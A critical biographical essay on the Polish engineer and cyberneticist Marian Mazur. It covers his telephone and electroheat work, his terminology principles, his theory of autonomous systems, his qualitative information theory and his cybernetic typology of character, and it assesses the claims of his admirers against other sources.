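# Marian Mazur (1909–1983): Polish electrical engineer and cyberneticist

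## Engineering career and the first steps towards cybernetics, 1909–1961

Marian Mazur (7 December 1909 – 21 January 1983) was a Polish electrical engineer who specialised in electrothermics, the engineering of electric heating. He later became better known for his work in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in a 1948 book, which Sienkiewicz (2009) treats as the theoretical culmination of many years of research on control and communication. The central idea of cybernetics is feedback. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with the set temperature, and switches the heater on or off according to the difference. Cyberneticists look for the same loop in a body that keeps itself at 37 degrees or a pilot who holds a course. Mazur contributed a general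 theory of what he called autonomous systems, which control themselves and counteract the loss of their ability to do so. He published it at 56, after a full engineering career.

Most published accounts of Mazur's engineering career come from admirers of his later work in cybernetics. Budajczak (2021), in *Education in Cybernetic Illumination by Marian Mazur*, summarises his life in a page, drawing on two Polish articles: J. Lechowski's scientific biography, published in the journal *Postępy Cybernetyki* in 1987, and a 2018 piece by M. H. Górny, whose title places Mazur among the "accursed scientists". These accounts are mostly reliable on dates and posts, but their superlatives need more caution.

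### Warsaw and the telephone work

Mazur was born in Radom, a town south of Warsaw that was then under Russian rule, and studied at the Electrical Faculty of the Warsaw University of Technology. His degree is usually dated to 1934, a date that Freeslow, in *Fizyka Życia*, takes from the Polish Wikipedia. Budajczak says he graduated at 25. Mazur turned 25 only in December 1934, so either he graduated in the last weeks of that year or his age was calculated from the years alone. The 1934 date fits his later career. He did a year of military service, then headed the electrical measurement laboratory at the State Telecommunications Institute, which he had to build from scratch, and two years later, in 1937, worked on telephones.

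In a manual telephone exchange, an operator connected calls by hand. When a caller lifted the receiver, a lamp lit up on the switchboard. The operator plugged a cord into the caller's socket, asked for the number, and plugged the other end into the socket for that number. Calls between cities took at least two operators, because the first had to find a free trunk line and contact a colleague at the far end, who then rang the subscriber. Callers often hung up and waited for the exchange to ring them back. An automatic connection replaces the operators with switches that respond to the caller's dial.

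Mazur worked out a theory of such a system, intended for the line from Warsaw to Katowice, and built a laboratory model of it. The outbreak of war in September 1939 cut short the pilot installation, so the system seems never to have carried ordinary traffic.

Andrzej Pawlak, to whom Mazur later spoke about his ideas, calls this work a world first, and Budajczak calls it innovative "on a global scale". These claims are plainly wrong if they refer to automatic telephony in general. Almon Strowger's automatic exchange opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892, and by the 1930s subscribers in many large cities dialled their own local calls. A group of exchanges around Weilheim in Bavaria had offered dialling between towns since 1923. But dialling was still rare over a distance like that from Warsaw to Katowice. American subscribers could not dial across the continent until 1951, and British subscribers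 could not dial their own trunk calls until 1958.

Dialling over long cables was difficult because a dial sends each digit as a series of short breaks in a direct current, and the transformers and amplifiers on such cables pass speech but block direct current. The digits have to be sent in another form, such as bursts of tone. A new solution would have been a respectable achievement in 1937, although telephone engineers in several countries were working on the same problem. Budajczak names no feature that would distinguish Mazur's model from theirs. The evidence supports little more than calling it an early Polish design for automatic trunk calls that was tried in the laboratory.

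### The idea of 1942 and the lost manuscript

Mazur's theory of autonomous systems goes back to 1942, the third year of the German occupation. He told Pawlak that the behaviour of the people around him had set him thinking. The occupation had put everyone under the same extreme conditions, yet they behaved quite differently, so the difference had to lie in the people themselves. Freeslow reports that Mazur set out to describe this difference, and above all character, with concepts from automatic control.

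This inference is weaker than it looks. Two people in occupied Warsaw lived under the same curfew and rationing, but one might have had children to hide and the other a brother in the resistance. Showing that character made the difference would require holding such circumstances fixed, which nobody could do in 1942. The observation explains why Mazur looked for stable properties inside a person, but it does not establish that they exist.

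Mazur wrote a first long version during the war, but it was destroyed in the Warsaw Uprising of August to October 1944, in which he took an active part. His mother, who had given him his love of music and poetry, died in Auschwitz.

If Mazur started in 1942, he was six years ahead of Wiener's book and a year ahead of the 1943 paper in which Arturo Rosenblueth, Wiener and Julian Bigelow explained purposeful behaviour by feedback. But because the manuscript is lost, nobody can compare the texts to check a claim of priority. By 1944 Mazur may have had anything from a promising analogy and a few definitions to most of his later theory.

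### Why the book took 24 years

*Cybernetyczna teoria układów samodzielnych*, the book that set out the theory, did not appear until 1966. Accounts of Mazur's life attribute the delay to the lost manuscript and to politics. Budajczak writes that in the first years after the war Mazur could not work on his version of cybernetics because the communist authorities regarded the subject as a bourgeois pseudoscience.

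The hostility was real, but the dates do not quite fit. Cybernetics could not have been condemned before Wiener's book came out in 1948, and the Soviet press campaign against it belongs to the early 1950s. As late as 1954, a year after Stalin's death, a standard Soviet dictionary of philosophy defined cybernetics as a reactionary pseudoscience. This changed in the summer of 1955, when *Voprosy filosofii*, the official Soviet journal of philosophy, printed "The Main Features of Cybernetics" by Sergei Sobolev, Anatoly Kitov and Alexey Lyapunov. Kitov, the principal author, had been lecturing on the subject since 1953 and had persuaded the other two to sign with him. They presented cybernetics as three bodies of theory, on information, on computers and on automatic control, and closed, for political protection, with a paragraph against foreign "reactionary philosophers" who misused it. In Poland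 the wider thaw followed in October 1956, when Władysław Gomułka returned to power.

The ban thus covers perhaps six of the 24 years. It cannot explain the delay from 1945 to 1948, when Mazur was helping the Ministry of Industry and Trade to develop the western territories that Poland had gained from Germany, or the delay in the decade after 1956. By 1962 he could publish a chapter of some 45 pages titled "Cybernetyka" in a volume on schools and technical progress that Budajczak lists. The rest of the delay was probably because Mazur had to write the theory again from the beginning and was busy with other work.

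### Electrothermics

After the war Mazur set up an electrothermal laboratory and researched infrared heating. In an infrared heater, a current heats a filament or ceramic rod to a high temperature, and the surface of the workpiece absorbs the energy it radiates. The air in between absorbs very little. The power radiated by each square centimetre of the element rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so an element at 1,200 kelvin radiates sixteen times as much as it does at 600. This makes the method quick and easy to control. It suits thin layers such as wet paint or damp cloth, but works badly on thick pieces, where heat still has to move slowly inwards by conduction.

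According to Budajczak, Mazur took refuge in electrothermics because cybernetics was closed to him. Mazur may have seen it that way afterwards, but electrothermics was also an obvious field for an electrical engineer in a country rebuilding its heavy industry, and he rose high in it.

*60 lat Polskiego Komitetu Elektrotermii SEP* (Barglik, Hering and Zgraja, 2017), a source from outside Mazur's circle, covers the history of the Polish Committee for Electroheat, a body within the Association of Polish Electrical Engineers. Bronisław Sochor of the Łódź University of Technology founded the committee in April 1957 with 17 specialists from universities and industry, and within months he had brought it into the field's international organisation. Mazur chaired the committee from 1960 to 1962. Its list of chairmen gives his affiliation as the Warsaw University of Technology, where he also lectured.

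In 1960, at the Polish committee's request, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets technical standards for electrical equipment, revived its prewar Technical Committee 27 on industrial electroheating. Mazur became the revived committee's first chairman. According to Barglik and colleagues, it was for many years the only standards committee run by an Eastern bloc country, and its secretariat is still in Warsaw. Budajczak instead places the chairmanship in an "International Electrothermal Organization", probably confusing the IEC committee with the International Union for Electroheat, a separate body that worked closely with it.

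The chairmanship was a substantial post, and it shows that foreign engineers accepted Mazur as a representative of the field. The leading Polish electrothermist of the day, however, was Sochor, who led the national committee before and after Mazur's two years, the second time for eleven years, and became president of the International Union in 1972.

Mazur is usually said to have become a professor in 1954, and reviewers in the early 1960s called him professor. According to Budajczak, he never received the title of full professor. Both can be true, because Poland had a lower and a higher grade of professor, and Mazur would have held the lower.

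### *Terminologia techniczna* (1961)

Standards committees spend much of their time deciding what to call things, and Mazur had also been doing this in Poland, in long discussions at the Central Commission for Electrical Vocabulary. Polish technical terms varied between fields. Physicists and chemists had different words for a molecule, doctors and engineers had different words for temperature, and engineers and physicists disagreed over two words for frequency. No institution had the authority to settle such disputes for the whole of technology. In *Terminologia techniczna* ("Technical Terminology"), a book of about 250 pages, Mazur tried to establish criteria for choosing terms so that the choice would not depend on taste. The first part sets out 14 principles for forming and judging terms, and the second applies them to disputed cases.

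| Principle | What Mazur asked for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Currency | Replace a widespread term only when necessary | The commoner the old name, the longer two names compete |
| Nativeness | Prefer Polish roots, within reason | Readers grasp and learn native words more easily |
| Internationality | Prefer roots that many languages share | Such terms help with reading foreign literature |
| Homogeneity | Do not mix native and foreign parts | *higrometr* or *wilgotnościomierz* for a humidity meter, never *higromierz* |
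| Logic | Let the name suggest the definition, preferably the function | *promiennik* ("radiator"), not "radiating lamp" |
| Systematicity | Let related names show their relation | *wyłącznik* and *przełącznik*, two kinds of *łącznik* (switch) |
| Concision | Say nothing twice | In *przejście dla pieszych* ("crossing for pedestrians") the last two words are superfluous |
| One meaning per term | Avoid ambiguous words | *wybrak* for a defective product, because *brak* also means "lack" |
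| One term per meaning | Avoid synonyms | *refrakcja* and *załamanie*, both "refraction" |
| Reproductivity | Choose words that yield verbs and adjectives | *zasobnik* failed to replace *akumulator*, having no verb to match |
| Uniformity | Keep one root through a family of terms | *wilgotnościomierz*, which goes with *wilgotność* (humidity) |
| Ease of use | Keep terms short and memorable | *wytop* (a melt), not *wytapianie* |
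| Emotionality | Avoid comic or emotive words | *kinofikacja*, roughly "cinemafication" |
| Correctness | Follow Polish word formation | Compounds such as *pracogodzina* (man-hour) are hard cases |

Some of the examples come from his laboratory. A *promiennik* is the radiating element of an infrared heater. Mazur preferred the word because it names what the device does, while the shape and materials of such devices keep changing.

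The principles conflict with one another. For the humidity meter, internationality and ease of use favour *higrometr*, while nativeness and uniformity favour *wilgotnościomierz*. Someone who already has a preference can usually find a principle to support it. Still, the list makes people state which principle they are relying on, which is some progress in a dispute previously based on habit and attachment.

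A linguist who reviewed the book made a more basic objection, to Mazur's distinction between linguists, who observe how a language develops, and terminologists, who shape names for use. Mazur had also called many technical terms artificial. The reviewer answered that Polish is one language, since an engineer who coins *promiennik* declines it exactly like *palnik* (burner) and chooses the suffix because it already forms new words in ordinary speech. Mazur partly conceded this by writing that people use invented terms by linguistic feel. The reviewer also pointed out that "emotionality" is a poor name for a rule against emotion, and so breaks Mazur's own principle of logic.

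Mazur predicted that the Polish word *inżynieria* (engineering) would disappear, but it is now in wide use. The linguist judged two neologisms that he defended, *zestyk* and *uchyb*, to be failures, but Polish engineers now use both every day. *Zestyk* is an electrical contact, and *uchyb* is the standard term for control error, the difference between the target value and the measured value.

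## The theoretical books of 1966 and 1970

*Cybernetyczna teoria układów samodzielnych* (1966) set out the theory Mazur had begun under the occupation. PWN, the state scientific publisher, issued the 228-page book. Its subject is the *układ samodzielny*, literally a "self-reliant system", which Mazur later renamed *system autonomiczny*, or autonomous system.

An automaton and an autonomous system both control themselves, but only the autonomous system acts to preserve its ability to do so. A thermostat can hold a room at 20 degrees, but it does not clean its contacts when they corrode. A mouse holds its body at about 37 degrees, and it also finds food, heals its cuts and flees predators. If it stopped doing these things, its temperature control would soon stop too. Freeslow lists cells, organisms and communities as autonomous systems in Mazur's sense.

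Mazur divided such a system into six parts:

- The receptor takes in information.
- The alimentator takes in energy and the matter that carries it, such as food.
- The correlator processes and stores information, and selects the reaction.
- The accumulator processes and stores energy.
- The homeostat counteracts disturbances to the system's balance, through the correlator and the accumulator.
- The effector acts on the surroundings.

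Węgrzyn (2013) explains in *Modelowanie systemów autonomicznych i optymalizacja ich sposobów na przetrwanie* that each part has exactly one function, which no other part shares. The parts therefore need not match organs. For example, a fox's jaws belong to the effector when they seize a vole and to the alimentator when they chew it.

If the fox does not eat for two days, the alimentator brings in nothing and the accumulator, mainly body fat, runs down. The homeostat responds by making the correlator more active. Mazur pictured the correlator as a network in which signals raise potentials at various points and energy flows between them along paths of differing conductivity. A rustle in the grass that would leave a well-fed fox lying still now produces a flow strong enough to set off a reaction. The correlator determines the movement, a pounce, while the accumulator powers it and the effector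 carries it out. If the fox catches a vole, the alimentator takes in the food, the accumulator refills, and the homeostat makes the correlator less active. The model represents learning as a rise in conductivity. The flow makes the path from rustle to pounce more conductive, so the same reaction happens more easily next time.

The homeostat has no direct connection to the effector. The result of the pounce reaches the homeostat only through the surroundings, in what the fox then perceives and eats. A failed pounce leaves the accumulator emptier, so the homeostat stimulates the correlator still more while the fox has less energy to act with. After enough failures, the fox can no longer hunt.

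Mazur deliberately took some names from psychology. He called the homeostat's influence on the correlator "emotion" and the correlator's influence on the homeostat "reflection". These names made it easier to extend the theory to human character, which he did ten years later, but they are not evidence that emotions work as the theory describes.

### Reactivity and power

Mazur measured how a system transforms a stimulus S into a reaction R by its reactivity:

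r = R / S

For example, if a stimulus of 10 units produced a reaction of 4, the reactivity would be 0.4. Węgrzyn assigns a reactivity of +1 to the accumulator and the correlator, which pass a stimulus on unchanged, and −1 to the homeostat, which reverses it. A disturbance of +10 would then produce a correction of −10.

When two systems react to each other, their reactivities multiply. Lubański (1973), in *Filozoficzne aspekty cybernetyki*, gives the example of a calm conversation that turns into a shouting match. If each speaker answers 1.2 times as loudly as the other just spoke, every exchange multiplies the volume by 1.44, and after five exchanges they are about six times as loud. If each answers at 0.8 times the volume, the conversation gets quieter.

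The ratio works well here because both quantities are loudness, but it is less useful for the fox. Węgrzyn measures the intensity of an action by its physical power. The sound of a vole carries a tiny fraction of a watt, while the pounce draws on energy the fox had already stored. Dividing the power of the pounce by that of the sound gives an enormous number that is of little use for understanding how the fox deals with sounds. Reactivity also does not include time. If the correction of −10 arrives after the disturbance has passed, it creates a new disturbance of the same size.

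The 1966 book also gives a formula for a system's total power:

P = n a c

Here c is the mass of the working material, a is its quality, and n is the power per unit of mass and quality. The material wears out, so a falls with age. The system can make up for this by growing, but growth costs upkeep, which Mazur took to be proportional to mass: P₀ = w c. The power left for acting on the surroundings is therefore

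P − P₀ = c (n a − w)

While n a is larger than w, a bigger body has more power to spare. Once a falls to w / n, a body of any size has no spare power, and the system dies of old age. If large and small bodies wear out at the same rate, growth can increase a system's power but not its lifespan. The assumption that upkeep rises in proportion to mass is rough. The Swiss-born physiologist Max Kleiber showed in 1932 that the resting energy use of mammals rises more slowly than their mass, so a kilogram of horse needs less energy to maintain than a kilogram of rabbit.

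### Autonomous machines

Mazur's definition specifies functions but not material, so it does not exclude machines. Strzelecki reports in *Jakościowa teoria informacji a koncepcje prawdy* (2014) that Mazur counted people, animals and machines among the systems that can have a source of motivation. Węgrzyn holds that a computer model can itself act as an autonomous system.

In the late 1940s William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, had already built a borderline case, small three-wheeled robots known as tortoises. They steered by light and returned to a lit hutch to recharge when their batteries ran low. A flat battery was the only threat to their self-control that they counteracted. When a valve burned out, Walter or his technician had to replace it. Animals cannot counteract every threat either, and the definition does not specify how many a system must counteract.

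It is also unclear where the system ends. Mazur let the investigator draw the boundary to suit the problem. A tortoise with its technician meets the definition quite well. A newborn baby cannot feed itself, but its crying brings food. By the same reasoning, a printer that warns of low ink is acting to keep itself running. Most people would object that the warning serves the owner. Węgrzyn describes an autonomous system as one that controls itself "in its own interest", but this brings back the notion of interest, which the definition was supposed to explain in terms of control.

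Strzelecki finds an infinite regress here. If something becomes a system only when an observer picks it out, and the observer is also a system, then another observer must have picked out the first. Strzelecki suggests avoiding the regress by accepting that systems exist before anyone describes them, as a fox exists before anyone draws a boundary around it. Mazur could accept this without losing much, since investigators would still choose which of the existing systems to study.

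### *Jakościowa teoria informacji*

The correlator processes information, so the theory needed an account of what information is. Mazur (1970) tried to supply one in *Jakościowa teoria informacji* ("A Qualitative Theory of Information"). Pacek, a later Polish writer on information, quotes Mazur's remark that nobody can answer the question "what is information?" without first understanding it.

The established theory came from the American engineer Claude Shannon, who in 1948 defined the amount of information in terms of probabilities. If a source can send several messages with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the average amount per message is

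H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A fair coin toss gives one bit. Shannon expressly set meaning aside, because a telephone company has to transmit sense and nonsense equally well.

Mazur defined a message as a physical state that differs in a definite way from another state in the path through which one system acts on another. He called messages at the start of the path originals and those at the end images. He defined information as the transformation of one message into another at the same place in the path, and a code as such a transformation along the path.

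Suppose a church stands 1 kilometre from a bridge and 3 kilometres from a mill. On a map at a scale of 1:50,000, these distances are 2 and 6 centimetres. The real distances are originals and the distances on the map are images. Multiplying the shorter distance by three gives the longer one, both on the ground and on the map, and this "times three" is the information. Dividing a real distance by 50,000 gives the distance on the map, and this division is the code. The map is faithful because the code leaves the relations between the distances unchanged.

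Mazur classified informing, the passage of information from originals to images, by what happens to those relations. Lubański, a philosopher at the Academy of Catholic Theology in Warsaw, quotes the definitions in *O pojęciu informacji* (1974), his critical study of the book. Applied to a map, the definitions give the following cases.

| Kind of informing | What happens | On a map |
|---|---|---|
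| Transinforming | The images contain the same information as the originals | Distances keep their proportions |
| Simulative pseudo-informing | One original has several images | One village appears under two names, as if there were two |
| Dissimulative pseudo-informing | Several originals share one image | The same symbol marks chapels and cathedrals |
| Simulative disinforming | An image has no original | The publisher adds a false street to catch copyists |
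| Dissimulative disinforming | An original has no image | A censor removes a barracks |
| Parainforming | The receiver relates a message to one outside the coding | Blue ink makes a polluted river seem clean |
| Metainforming | Relations between separate sets of messages pass on unchanged | An old map and a new one together show how far a river has moved |

Transinforming can also happen without the change of scale that a map involves. A letter delivers the original itself, and a tracing of a technical drawing delivers an equal copy. Lubański's best example is the courtroom oath. A witness who promises to tell the truth promises transinforming, "the whole truth" rules out dissimulative disinforming, and "nothing but the truth" rules out simulative disinforming. Some of the categories are very broad. Simulative disinforming covers a forged signature, a false fire alarm and an actor playing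 Hamlet. Simulative pseudo-informing covers synonyms, a prism that splits white light, and a disease with several symptoms.

Mazur then counted pieces of information in two ways. The number D of describing pieces is the smallest number with which one can determine any message in a set. The number H of identifying pieces is the smallest number with which one can pick out a particular message. Suppose a map has 64 squares and a well lies in one of them. Describing the set takes 64 pieces. Checking the squares one at a time could take anything from 1 to 63 checks, but asking each time which half of the remaining squares contains the well always takes six. In general

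H = log₂ D

When all squares are equally likely, this is Shannon's amount of information. Mazur separated three things that people often confuse: the information itself (such as "times three"), the number of pieces of information that describe a set of messages, and the number that identify one of those messages. Shannon's theory measures only the last.

Mazur complained that Shannon's theory could not determine how much information there is in a given map or in the sentence "It is now 1968". The complaint is fair to a point, because Shannon's formula needs a set of possible messages with probabilities, and a single map has neither. But by 1965 the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov had defined the amount of information in a single object as the length of the shortest program that produces it. The American Ray Solomonoff had published a similar idea in 1964.

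The classification of distortions also overlaps with Shannon's work. Shannon had measures for the uncertainty that remains about the original once the image is known, which arises when several originals share an image, and for the spread of images that one original can produce. Mazur added a vocabulary for faults that have no probabilities attached, such as barracks that a censor has removed from a map. An editor checking the map can use that vocabulary without knowing how often censors remove barracks.

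Lubański judged the book interesting but unfinished. He accepted that it generalised the quantitative theory in a way and gave a second way to derive the formula for the amount of information. His main objection was that Mazur explains what transmitting information is, which is not the question he poses. Mazur's definition leaves out both the content that information has in ordinary use and the conscious person who usually gives or receives it. Lubański also found the mathematics elementary, some proofs trivial, and the central idea hard to see among so many definitions, although Mazur did not define "transforming" or "compound transformation".

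Strzelecki gives two examples of what the theory cannot do without content. In Mazur's analysis, the statement "It is 2014" multiplies the unit of one year by 2014. The operation is the same in any year, so it cannot show whether the statement is true. The theory also does not distinguish a resident who remarks that a light is on in an empty room from a loudspeaker in an automated house that plays the same words. Strzelecki argues that only the resident makes a judgement. The difference may not matter to an engineer, since either message gets the light switched off, but Mazur had promised a general account of information in the book.

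### Comparison with Western work

Freeslow calls Mazur a scientist of world rank and thinks the Iron Curtain hurt his chances of a Nobel Prize, although there is no Nobel Prize for cybernetics. Much of the 1966 book closely resembles earlier work. Wiener had already treated feedback in animals and machines together. In 1948 W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, built a machine that he named the homeostat. It had four connected units, each with a needle that had to stay near the centre. When a needle strayed too far, a switch changed that unit's connections at random, and the changes continued until all four needles settled. In *Design for a Brain* (1952) Ashby described survival as keeping a few essential variables, such as body temperature, within limits. Mazur's homeostat maintains a very similar balance.

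Polish readers had access to these ideas before 1966. Lubański cites a 1963 Polish edition of Ashby's *Introduction to Cybernetics* and a 1963 book by Henryk Greniewski and Maria Kempisty that describes simple elements such as the "copier", which repeats a stimulus, and the "negator", which reverses it. Mazur's reactivities of +1 and −1 are similar to these two elements, but expressed as numbers.

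Ashby also went further than Mazur on regulation. Mazur's reactivity of −1 describes a perfect regulator but not what is needed to build one. Ashby's random switching explains how a system can find a new response when the old one fails. Under his law of requisite variety, any regulator can hold an outcome steady only if it has enough different responses to match the disturbances.

The best case for Mazur's originality is his treatment of energy and self-preservation. Ashby took the energy supply for granted and defined cybernetics as the study of systems open to energy but closed to information and control. Mazur's system has to obtain energy, store it and use part of it to maintain itself, so it can run out of energy and age. Mazur also made self-preservation part of the system's definition, several years before the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela defined living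 things, in the early 1970s, as systems that continually produce their own components.

The case is weaker for the 1970 book. In 1952, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap had proposed measuring a sentence's content by how many possible states of the world it rules out. The British physicist Donald MacKay had studied since the 1950s what a message changes in its receiver. Both approaches dealt with the content that Lubański found missing from Mazur's work.

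### Later models and the question of prediction

Critics can object that Mazur's theory gives new names to familiar facts and predicts nothing. For example, saying that hunger lowers the potential of a fox's accumulator adds little to saying that the fox is hungry. One reply is that a common vocabulary is useful, though this does not show that the theory is true. Lubański credited cybernetics in general with giving physiologists and electronics engineers a shared language, so that each could borrow the other's results.

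A stronger reply is that the model can be simulated and shown to be wrong. Mazur held that a system does best if it grows fast in its youth and then stops, and that the homeostat regulates this growth. In 1979 the Kraków engineer Ryszard Tadeusiewicz published computer simulations of autonomous systems in a changing environment. According to Węgrzyn, the simulated systems never limited their growth, although they could have. Węgrzyn concludes that lack of space stops growth, and adds that the homeostat in Mazur's diagram has no means of stopping it. The simulations also found that systems were more likely to survive if they had inherited information, impulsive behaviour early in life and some power that did not depend on the surroundings, as when parents feed their young. Nobody could have known these results from the definitions alone, but they describe simulated systems and would need checking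 against animals.

Applications to real organisms have been less convincing. Adam Lech and colleagues weighed caterpillars of the pine beauty moth, watched the adults fly, and applied the power formula. In the figures that Węgrzyn reproduces, the caterpillar's spare power falls from 0.19 in the fifth week to 0.015 in the eighth, when it pupates, and the adult's reaches zero in the sixth week, when it dies. The results agree well with the life cycle, but mass was the only measured quantity in the formula. Lech's team found the other coefficients by trial, and the quality of the material rises from 0.35 in the caterpillar to 0.60 in the moth. Choosing coefficients this freely could make the formula fit almost any life history.

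Węgrzyn's own formal work has a similar weakness. He defines a system's effectiveness as the value of the information it gives out divided by the value of what it takes in, then assumes that this equals the power it takes in divided by the power it gives out. This lets him calculate effectiveness without measuring information, and he gets 5.05 for a pine tree and 1.1 for a human being. Węgrzyn says that people overtook the pine by teaching their children, which he calculates took 18 generations. A simpler explanation for the pine's higher score is that the ratio does not measure effectiveness. He also reduces the autonomous system to two elements that each pass half their input to the other, and finds similar structures in benzene and DNA. But a benzene ring is not an autonomous system by Mazur's definition, because it is stable without acting to remain stable.

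Lech made one risky prediction in 1985, when he calculated from Mazur's parameters that a pine can tolerate only about a 20 per cent change in its conditions. He also dismissed breeding pollution-resistant trees as fantasy. But by 1973 American researchers had already reported that eastern white pines differ in their tolerance of sulphur dioxide and ozone, and that these differences are partly heritable.

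## "Cybernetics and Character" (1976) and its critics

*Cybernetyka i charakter* ("Cybernetics and Character") reached general readers, unlike Mazur's earlier theoretical books. PIW, a state publisher of mainly literary works, issued it in 1976. In it, Mazur asks why people behave differently under the same conditions, a question that had occupied him in 1942, and answers it by treating a human being as an autonomous system.

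The publisher Aula released a corrected and enlarged edition of Mazur's *Cybernetyka i charakter* in 1996, 13 years after his death, and a Warsaw business college published another edition in 1999.

### Problems that cross disciplines

Mazur began by criticising specialisation. Because a human brain can hold only so much information, each generation of scientists had mastered a smaller share of a growing body of knowledge. Sciences split into branches and branches into specialities, each with its own vocabulary, until a scientist could spend a lifetime on one fragment of one problem. Mazur thought this had led scientists into a worse error, treating reality as if it were divided in the same way as their departments.

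His example, which Freeslow quotes, is bread. Farmers grow the grain, millers grind it, engineers design the ovens, chemists study how dough ferments, and doctors study whether the bread is healthy, yet most people would say that making bread belongs to bakers. Mazur concluded that a solution is no solution if it leaves out factors because they belong to other specialists. He added that a village housewife with a clay oven built by her husband made tastier bread than industry did with all its agronomists, engineers and doctors.

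The example supports a weaker conclusion than the one Mazur drew. A microbiologist who knows nothing about ovens can breed a better yeast that benefits every baker. The housewife example does show that one person in charge of the whole process may notice what a team of specialists misses. But she relied on practice and had no general science of control either.

Mazur wanted cybernetics, together with mathematics and logic, to supply the common language. He listed logic separately from mathematics because many problems that cross disciplines involve concepts without numbers. He also held that mathematics can show that a calculation is right but not that a statement is. This understates mathematics, since Euclid proved the statement that there is no largest prime number. Mazur's advice to define terms and check inferences even when nothing can be measured does not depend on that mistake.

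He also divided problems into cognitive ones, which call for finding something out, and decision problems, which call for changing something. Finding out whether a boy fidgets in class because he is bored or because he is ill is a cognitive problem, while choosing whether to move him to another class is a decision problem. A decision depends on what someone wants as well as on the facts, so a teacher who wants a quiet classroom and a parent who wants a happy child can agree on every fact about the boy and still choose differently. In his theory of character, Mazur moved from a claim about what people are like to advice about what to do with them.

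### Why nobody can remake character

Mazur defined character as the set of a person's rigid control properties. Control properties determine how a person's behaviour leads to definite changes in other systems. Some change with a person's surroundings, as when someone learns a language or picks up a habit. Rigid ones are those that surroundings cannot change except by damaging the person, as a head injury might. By this definition, upbringing, persuasion and training cannot alter character, so Mazur advised changing the situation when it conflicts with a person's character.

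Suppose a young man who likes company and novelty spends his days checking invoices, and makes more errors every month. His manager could send him on a course in concentration or threaten his bonus. Mazur would advise her to move him to the sales counter instead, and that might well be right. But the same advice does harm when what looks like character is only inexperience. For example, a manager who assumes that a shy trainee cannot learn to speak in public will never give her the practice she needs.

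The conclusion that nobody can remake character is true by definition, just as it is true by definition that no bachelor is married. That does not establish that any actual property is rigid. If a spendthrift learns to save, Mazur can say that overspending was never part of his character, and if he fails to learn, that it was. In 2017 the American psychologist Brent Roberts and colleagues pooled 207 studies of therapy and other interventions and found that personality traits, above all emotional stability, had changed noticeably within months. Mazur could accept these results and reply that the traits that changed were not rigid. To say anything about actual people, he had to name particular properties and show that they were rigid.

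Mazur named three traits that concern the correlator, the part of the system that processes and stores information. Intelligence is the ability to process information, quickness in learning is the ease of storing it, and talent is a special aptitude for one kind of information, such as music. Rating each trait as high or low gives eight types, which are illustrated by eight imaginary pupils at a music school.

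| Intelligence | Quickness in learning | Talent for music | The pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Masters harmony in weeks and composes with it |
| High | High | Low | Comes top in theory but writes dull music |
| High | Low | High | Composes well but takes months to memorise a piece |
| High | Low | Low | Analyses a score well after slow study, and would do as well in law |
| Low | High | High | Repeats a song after one hearing but cannot explain it |
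| Low | High | Low | Memorises rules without seeing their use |
| Low | Low | High | Improvises beautifully on one instrument after years of practice |
| Low | Low | Low | Struggles with all of it |

Cutting each scale in two loses information, since pupils just above and just below the line are nearly alike but count as different types. The claim that intelligence is rigid is also doubtful. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled data on more than 600,000 people and found that each extra year of schooling raises intelligence test scores by one to five points. Mazur could reply that tests measure acquired skill rather than underlying ability, but he would then need another way to measure that ability.

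### Dynamism

Mazur built his best-known typology on a property that concerns energy. It grew out of his power formula of 1966, in which a system's power depends on the mass and quality of its material. Biernacka, Obidziński and Zaborek (2023), in *Charakter w perspektywie psychocybernetycznej*, set out the 1976 version. Mazur assumed that mass grows quickly at first and then levels off, while quality falls by the same proportion every year:

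mass = c₁ (1 − e^(−Ct))

quality = a₀ e^(−At)

Here c₁ is the full-grown mass, a₀ is the original quality, t is time, and e is about 2.718. C is the coefficient of growth and A is the coefficient of ageing. Dynamism is the logarithm of their ratio:

D = log (C / A)

With logarithms to base 10, a system whose coefficient of growth is ten times its coefficient of ageing has a dynamism of 1. The dynamism is 0 if the two coefficients are equal and −1 if growth is a tenth of ageing. Another base would change the size of the nonzero values but not their signs.

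A system's power is proportional to its mass multiplied by its quality, so the ratio of C to A determines how close it gets to the power it would have at full size with unworn material. If C is 0.1 a year and A is 0.01, after ten years the system has 63 per cent of its full mass and 90 per cent of its original quality, which gives it 57 per cent of that power. Its power peaks at 72 per cent of that level at about the age of 24. With a ratio of 1 the peak is only 25 per cent, and with a ratio of 0.1 it is under 4 per cent, because the material wears out long before the body reaches full size.

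Mazur took positive dynamism to mean a surplus of energy, which a person needs to disperse, and negative dynamism to mean a shortage, which makes a person accumulate. He divided the scale into five classes and listed 35 differences between them, without claiming the list was complete. Ziębacz (2024) gives some of these differences in English in *The Dynamism of Character as a Tool for Supporting Teachers*.

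| Class | Dynamism | Energy and information | Possessions | Rules | Winning people over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exodynamic | Strongly positive | Disperses everything | Wasteful | Ignores them on a whim | Personal charm |
| Exostatic | Fairly positive | Disperses much, accumulates little | Generous | Rejects those that do not suit | Wit and elegance |
| Static | Near zero | Disperses as much as it accumulates | Thrifty | Keeps them | Proving a cause just |
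| Endostatic | Fairly negative | Disperses little, accumulates much | Stingy | Bends them when necessary | Showing that a view is useful |
| Endodynamic | Strongly negative | Accumulates everything | Greedy | Makes them for others | Hinting at rewards |

If five colleagues each received an unexpected bonus of a month's pay, the exodynamic one would throw a party and have nothing left by Monday. The exostatic one would buy a striking coat and take friends to dinner. The static one would spend half and save half, and the endostatic one would buy a comfortable chair and bank nearly all of the bonus. The endodynamic one would lend the money to a colleague whose vote will matter next year.

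These portraits are easy to recognise, but nothing in the formulas connects a body's spare power with what its owner does with money. The connection is doubtful even for energy. Mazur classed children as exodynamic, though a growing child stores matter in its own body. A bear stores fat in autumn because food is plentiful. Freeslow praises Mazur for explaining thinking, and even the need for sleep, by energy, potential and conductivity, without appealing to psychological observations. But this left him with no observations to check his derivation against.

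### Change over a lifetime

Mazur held that dynamism shifts with age from exodynamic towards endodynamic, at a speed that varies between people. Some become endodynamic quite young and others never do. This need not contradict the claim that character is rigid, because a rigid property is one that surroundings cannot change, and ageing is an internal process.

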